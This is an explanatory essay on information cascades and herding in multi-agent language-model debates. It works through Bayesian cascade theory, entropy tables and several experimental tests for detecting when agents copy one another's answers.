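Onset is easy to identify in a system that stores private signals separately from public belief. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents such a system for tasks like deciding from a stream of posts whether a user spreads hate speech. In each agent, a language model extracts a few features from a post, such as whether it indicates violence, and these features are the private signal. A small program then combines the signal with the public belief using Bayes' rule and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the decision but not the signal.

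With two possible states and equally bad errors, an agent follows its signal only while public belief is between 1 − p and p. For p = 0.7, this learning region runs from 30% to 70%. The agent is in the herding region when public belief is outside that range, and it then makes the same decision whatever its signal is. In the worked example, agent 3 copies the first two answers because they match and put public belief at 75.3%. A more accurate language model widens the learning region, which runs from 10% to 90% at p = 0.9.

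Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a cascade begins after a finite number of agents with probability 1. Public belief is a martingale bounded between 0 and 1, so it must converge. But in the learning region, where decisions reveal signals, each decision multiplies or divides the odds by p/(1 − p), which is 2.33 for p = 0.7. Public belief therefore can't converge inside this region and must eventually leave it, which starts a cascade. The result still holds if each agent also sees the signals of a fixed number of its predecessors.

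The starting belief can determine the outcome. In the paper's hate-speech simulations, agents that started with a 41% belief that a user was harmless settled on "harmless" after a few posts, even when the user was hateful.

In this system, the language model only supplies the signal. The program defers to other agents, and it herds because its designers had it apply Bayes' rule without access to earlier signals. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model ignores its own reasoning when it reads other agents' answers.

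Jain and Krishnamurthy also propose a way to delay herding. Agents publish their signals instead of their decisions until public belief in some state of interest, such as "this user spreads hate speech", passes a threshold, and then they herd. Publishing more signals makes the final decision more accurate, but it reveals more about the private texts behind them and delays the announcement. They prove that a threshold policy of this kind is optimal under certain conditions on the costs and signals. Their algorithm can learn the threshold by trial and error without knowing how accurate the signals are.

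Suppose p = 0.7, public belief starts at 50% and the threshold is 95%. A lead of three signals raises that belief to 92.7% and a lead of four raises it to 96.7%, so the agents stop at a lead of four. If the user does spread hate speech, the agents need ten signals on average to reach that lead. If the user does not, the agents reach it in only 3.4% of cases, far below the 24.7% of cascades that are wrong when agents publish only their decisions.

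In the paper's simulation, higher thresholds led to lower costs. The text attributes this to earlier stopping, but a figure caption attributes it to later stopping. The caption must be right, because belief can't reach a higher threshold sooner than a lower one. Privacy is rarely a concern in a debate over an exam question, so the agents can publish all their signals at the start, as they do in an independent round.

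### Repeating the whole debate

Output uncertainty can detect one effect of a cascade if someone runs the debate several times, because between-run entropy is positive when some runs end with B and others with D. Hashemi and colleagues used the same idea when they compared parallel song worlds.

The table shows the between-run entropy of the majority answer for p = 0.7, if every run draws new private signals.

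| Agents | Wrong majority, independent | Between-run entropy, independent | Wrong majority, in sequence | Between-run entropy, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.88 bits | 30.0% | 0.88 bits |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.75 bits | 25.8% | 0.82 bits |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.64 bits | 24.9% | 0.81 bits |
| 11 | 7.8% | 0.40 bits | 24.7% | 0.81 bits |

For eleven independent voters, for example, the entropy is

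H = −(0.078 log₂ 0.078 + 0.922 log₂ 0.922) = 0.287 + 0.108 = 0.40 bits.

As the number of independent voters grows, the result becomes more repeatable and its entropy approaches zero. In a cascade, additional agents only copy, so the entropy stays near 0.81 bits. If indifferent agents follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the entropy settles at 0.62 bits, still well above the figure for eleven independent voters.

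The gap between independent voting and answering in sequence is too small to be useful with three agents, the number in many debate experiments. Even with eleven agents, a few repeats of a single question aren't enough to tell the two apart reliably. Ten runs all give the same answer 44% of the time if the agents vote independently and 6% of the time if they answer in sequence.

The runs also need a source of variation. With randomness set to zero, every run of a sequential debate may be identical, and between-run entropy would then be zero even if every agent copied the first. Changing the speaking order between runs would help only if the agents differ.

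High between-run entropy does not prove that a cascade occurred either. If the first speaker finds a persuasive argument for B in some runs and for D in others, and the other agents accept the argument on its merits, the final answers will vary just as much.

Like the others, this test fails when agents share errors, because repeating a debate changes the random draws but not the agents' training. Suppose a model answers the same 70% of questions correctly every time and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the rest. Every run on a given question then ends with the same answer, so between-run entropy is zero whether that answer is right or wrong, and whether or not the agents read each other's responses.

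Low between-run entropy means that the procedure gives a repeatable answer, but that answer can be wrong if the copies share a leaning towards it. If each copy picks the wrong option 70% of the time on a particular question, a majority of eleven independent voters will choose it in 92.2% of runs. The between-run entropy is then 0.40 bits, the same as if they had leaned equally strongly towards the right answer.

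### Asking again with the history hidden

A more direct test is to ask an agent the same question without showing it the other agents' answers. If it usually answers D on its own but B after reading two other agents' answers of B, the debate has probably changed its answer. Xu and colleagues used standalone answers this way to decide which agent had prevailed.

One standalone answer may not be enough, even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, five GPT-4o agents with identical prompts and zero temperature disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. By contrast, in a small check by Li and colleagues, Gemini Flash-Lite gave the same opening answers in repeated tests of 20 questions. The number of repeats needed therefore depends on the model.

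Models also change their answers when they don't see their peers', as *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) warns, so a fair comparison lets agents revise alone. Li and colleagues did this by giving each agent the debate prompt with only its own previous answer. Over 12 settings, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when tied votes counted as wrong. It led to fewer collapses into a wrong answer but more ties. Much of the benefit of reading peers' answers came from breaking ties, since when ties counted for their expected value, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of revising alone.

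Hiding the history has a more basic limitation as a test for onset. It shows what an agent tends to answer alone, but the reasoning from that separate run isn't in the agent's prompt when it speaks in the debate. An experimenter could add that reasoning to the prompt and vary it to estimate Δ, but this changes the debate because the agent then has its own answer in its prompt before it speaks.

Measuring a model's internal activity may avoid this problem. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents completed a statement alone and then saw peers give a different answer. Agents that adopted their peers' answer still internally represented the premise behind their original one. This held in all four models, even when the experimenters hid or removed the original answer from the prompt. The result is compatible with a cascade, in which agents keep their private signals but don't act on them.

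The same researchers then artificially strengthened the internal representation of the original premise. This restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma. The Qwen result suggests herding without a complete cascade, since a strong enough signal could still change the answer. But the artificial signal may have been stronger than any the models would produce on their own.

### Asking privately

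A private query keeps the debate history in the prompt but asks an agent for an answer that no other agent will see. It can detect agents whose public answers differ from their private beliefs. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports that most studies comparing public and private answers find agents agreeing in public while keeping their own view in private, but its own experiment found the reverse. When one agent kept repeating a false claim, the others often came to accept it privately but rarely endorsed it in public, so most of the change did not appear in the transcript.

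Batra and colleagues also found that Qwen's private answers on public policy and moral trade-offs changed 15 to 20 points more often than its written ones during debate. But on the same subjects, the private answers changed up to 19 points less often during debate than when the agents did not communicate. A change in private answers is therefore weak evidence of influence without a comparison group.

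An agent's private probabilities can reveal a cascade because they still depend on its own signal. In the worked example, agent 3 assigns B a higher probability if its own signal is B. Private answers alone can't reveal a cascade, because an agent in one would give the copied answer in private too.

In their 2004 laboratory experiment, Çelen and Kariv questioned people even more directly. Each participant's private signal was a number between −10 and 10. Before seeing it, participants chose a cutoff and committed to one answer if the signal was above it and the other if it was below. A cutoff at either end of the range means no signal would change the person's answer, which is a cascade. A cutoff close to either end means only a rare, strong signal would change it, which is herding without a cascade. An experimenter could ask a language model for a similar cutoff, but would have to check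 that the model later follows it.

Another option is to measure how much evidence it takes to break a run of identical guesses. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2009) had poorly informed people guess in sequence, then had better-informed people guess after watching them. In a second experiment, they also asked participants for their beliefs. Comparing groups with different amounts of private information can show whether people in such a run disregard all private signals or only weak ones.

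### Changing an early answer

The third test replaces an early answer and reruns the rest of the debate. *MACIE* (2025) describes a general version for groups of AI agents. It overrides one agent's actions, uses a learned model to predict how the others would respond, and compares the outcome with what originally happened. It repeats this several times and averages the results, because a single alternative run could differ by chance. In a debate, the experimenter can run the agents again instead of predicting their responses.

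In the 1992 model, changing the first answer has a very large effect. With p = 0.7 and B the right answer, the group ends up on B 96% of the time if the first answer is B:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.753 = 0.963.

If the first answer is B, agent 2 also answers B with probability 85%, which starts a cascade. Otherwise the two answers cancel out and the process starts again. If the experimenter changes the first answer to D, the probability that the group ends up on B falls by 70 percentage points, from 96% to 26% (0.35 × 0.753), although the first answer is right only 70% of the time.

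A large effect shows that later agents depend on the early answer, but not whether they copied it or were convinced by the first agent's argument. To help distinguish these, the experimenter can change the answer and the argument separately, or shorten the history. If agents are harder to sway after seeing ten answers of B than after seeing two, they are probably counting copied answers as further evidence, like the naive observers in *Learning to Unlearn*, whose confidence can grow without limit.

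The table compares the three tests for a debate with three agents and four rounds, or twelve turns.

| Test | What it detects | What it can't show | Extra answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the history | What an agent would answer alone | Whether that view still affects its answer in the debate | 3 per repeat, one for each agent |
| Ask privately | A gap between stated and private answers | A cascade, unless the agent also gives a reliable probability | 12, one for each turn |
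| Change the first answer | Whether later answers depend on it | Whether agents copied the answer or accepted the argument | 11 per repeat |

With ten repeats, hiding the history takes 30 extra answers and changing the first answer takes 110. Private queries take the fewest, but a single answer per turn isn't enough to distinguish influence from chance.

### Predicting a group from one agent

Measuring how one agent responds to others may make repeated debates unnecessary. Before running any debates, Li and colleagues challenged models with eight counterarguments per question. The arguments had four levels of strength, and each was shown once alone and once with a note that two other agents agreed with it. Model families that changed their answers more often also lost more of their correct majorities in debate (rank correlation 0.89). The models' initial accuracy predicted these losses almost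 as well (correlation −0.82), and the relationship that remained after adjusting for accuracy could be due to chance.

The increase in a model's rate of changing its answer when two agents supported the argument had almost no correlation with its collapse rate (0.02 across 14 models). This is evidence against simple conformity as the main cause of collapse. Collapse depended instead on how readily the model gave up its answer at all.

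In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) predicted the behaviour of whole networks from one agent's responses. They showed Mistral 7B a political post, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it. They repeated each combination of m and k 200 times to estimate the chance of sharing, f(m, k).

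An agent that declines to share gets another chance whenever more of its contacts share the post. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if f is 10% with one sharing contact and 40% with two, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%. Baumann and Starnini used F in a mathematical model of spread through networks, then compared its predictions with simulations in which a language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. The predictions were close for all four posts and three types of network, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. For two posts, the language-model agents spread the post slightly earlier than predicted.

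The predictions were accurate only if the measurements accounted for how many contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. In networks where a few agents had many contacts, the simplified model, which ignored this difference, predicted that posts would spread widely from almost no initial sharers, when in fact several percent of the agents had to share them first. Full measurement took about two million queries per post.

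In that paper, "cascade" means the spread of sharing, and the agents have no private signal to ignore. They have no memory and see only a count, so a table of how they respond to each count describes their behavior almost completely. Debaters, however, read arguments, which differ from run to run even when the answers are the same.

A similar calculation for a sequential debate would need responses measured separately for each private signal. Suppose three agents have signals that are right 70% of the time, and always give the answer their signal supports if earlier agents gave it too. With a contrary signal, agent 2 follows agent 1 half the time, and agent 3 follows two matching answers 80% of the time instead of always. Agent 3's Δ is then 0.2, so this is not a complete cascade. All three agents nevertheless end up wrong in

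0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 16.8%

of debates, compared with 19.5% in a true cascade and 2.7% if they answered independently. A sequential debate can therefore produce almost as many unanimous errors as a cascade without ever reaching cascade onset.
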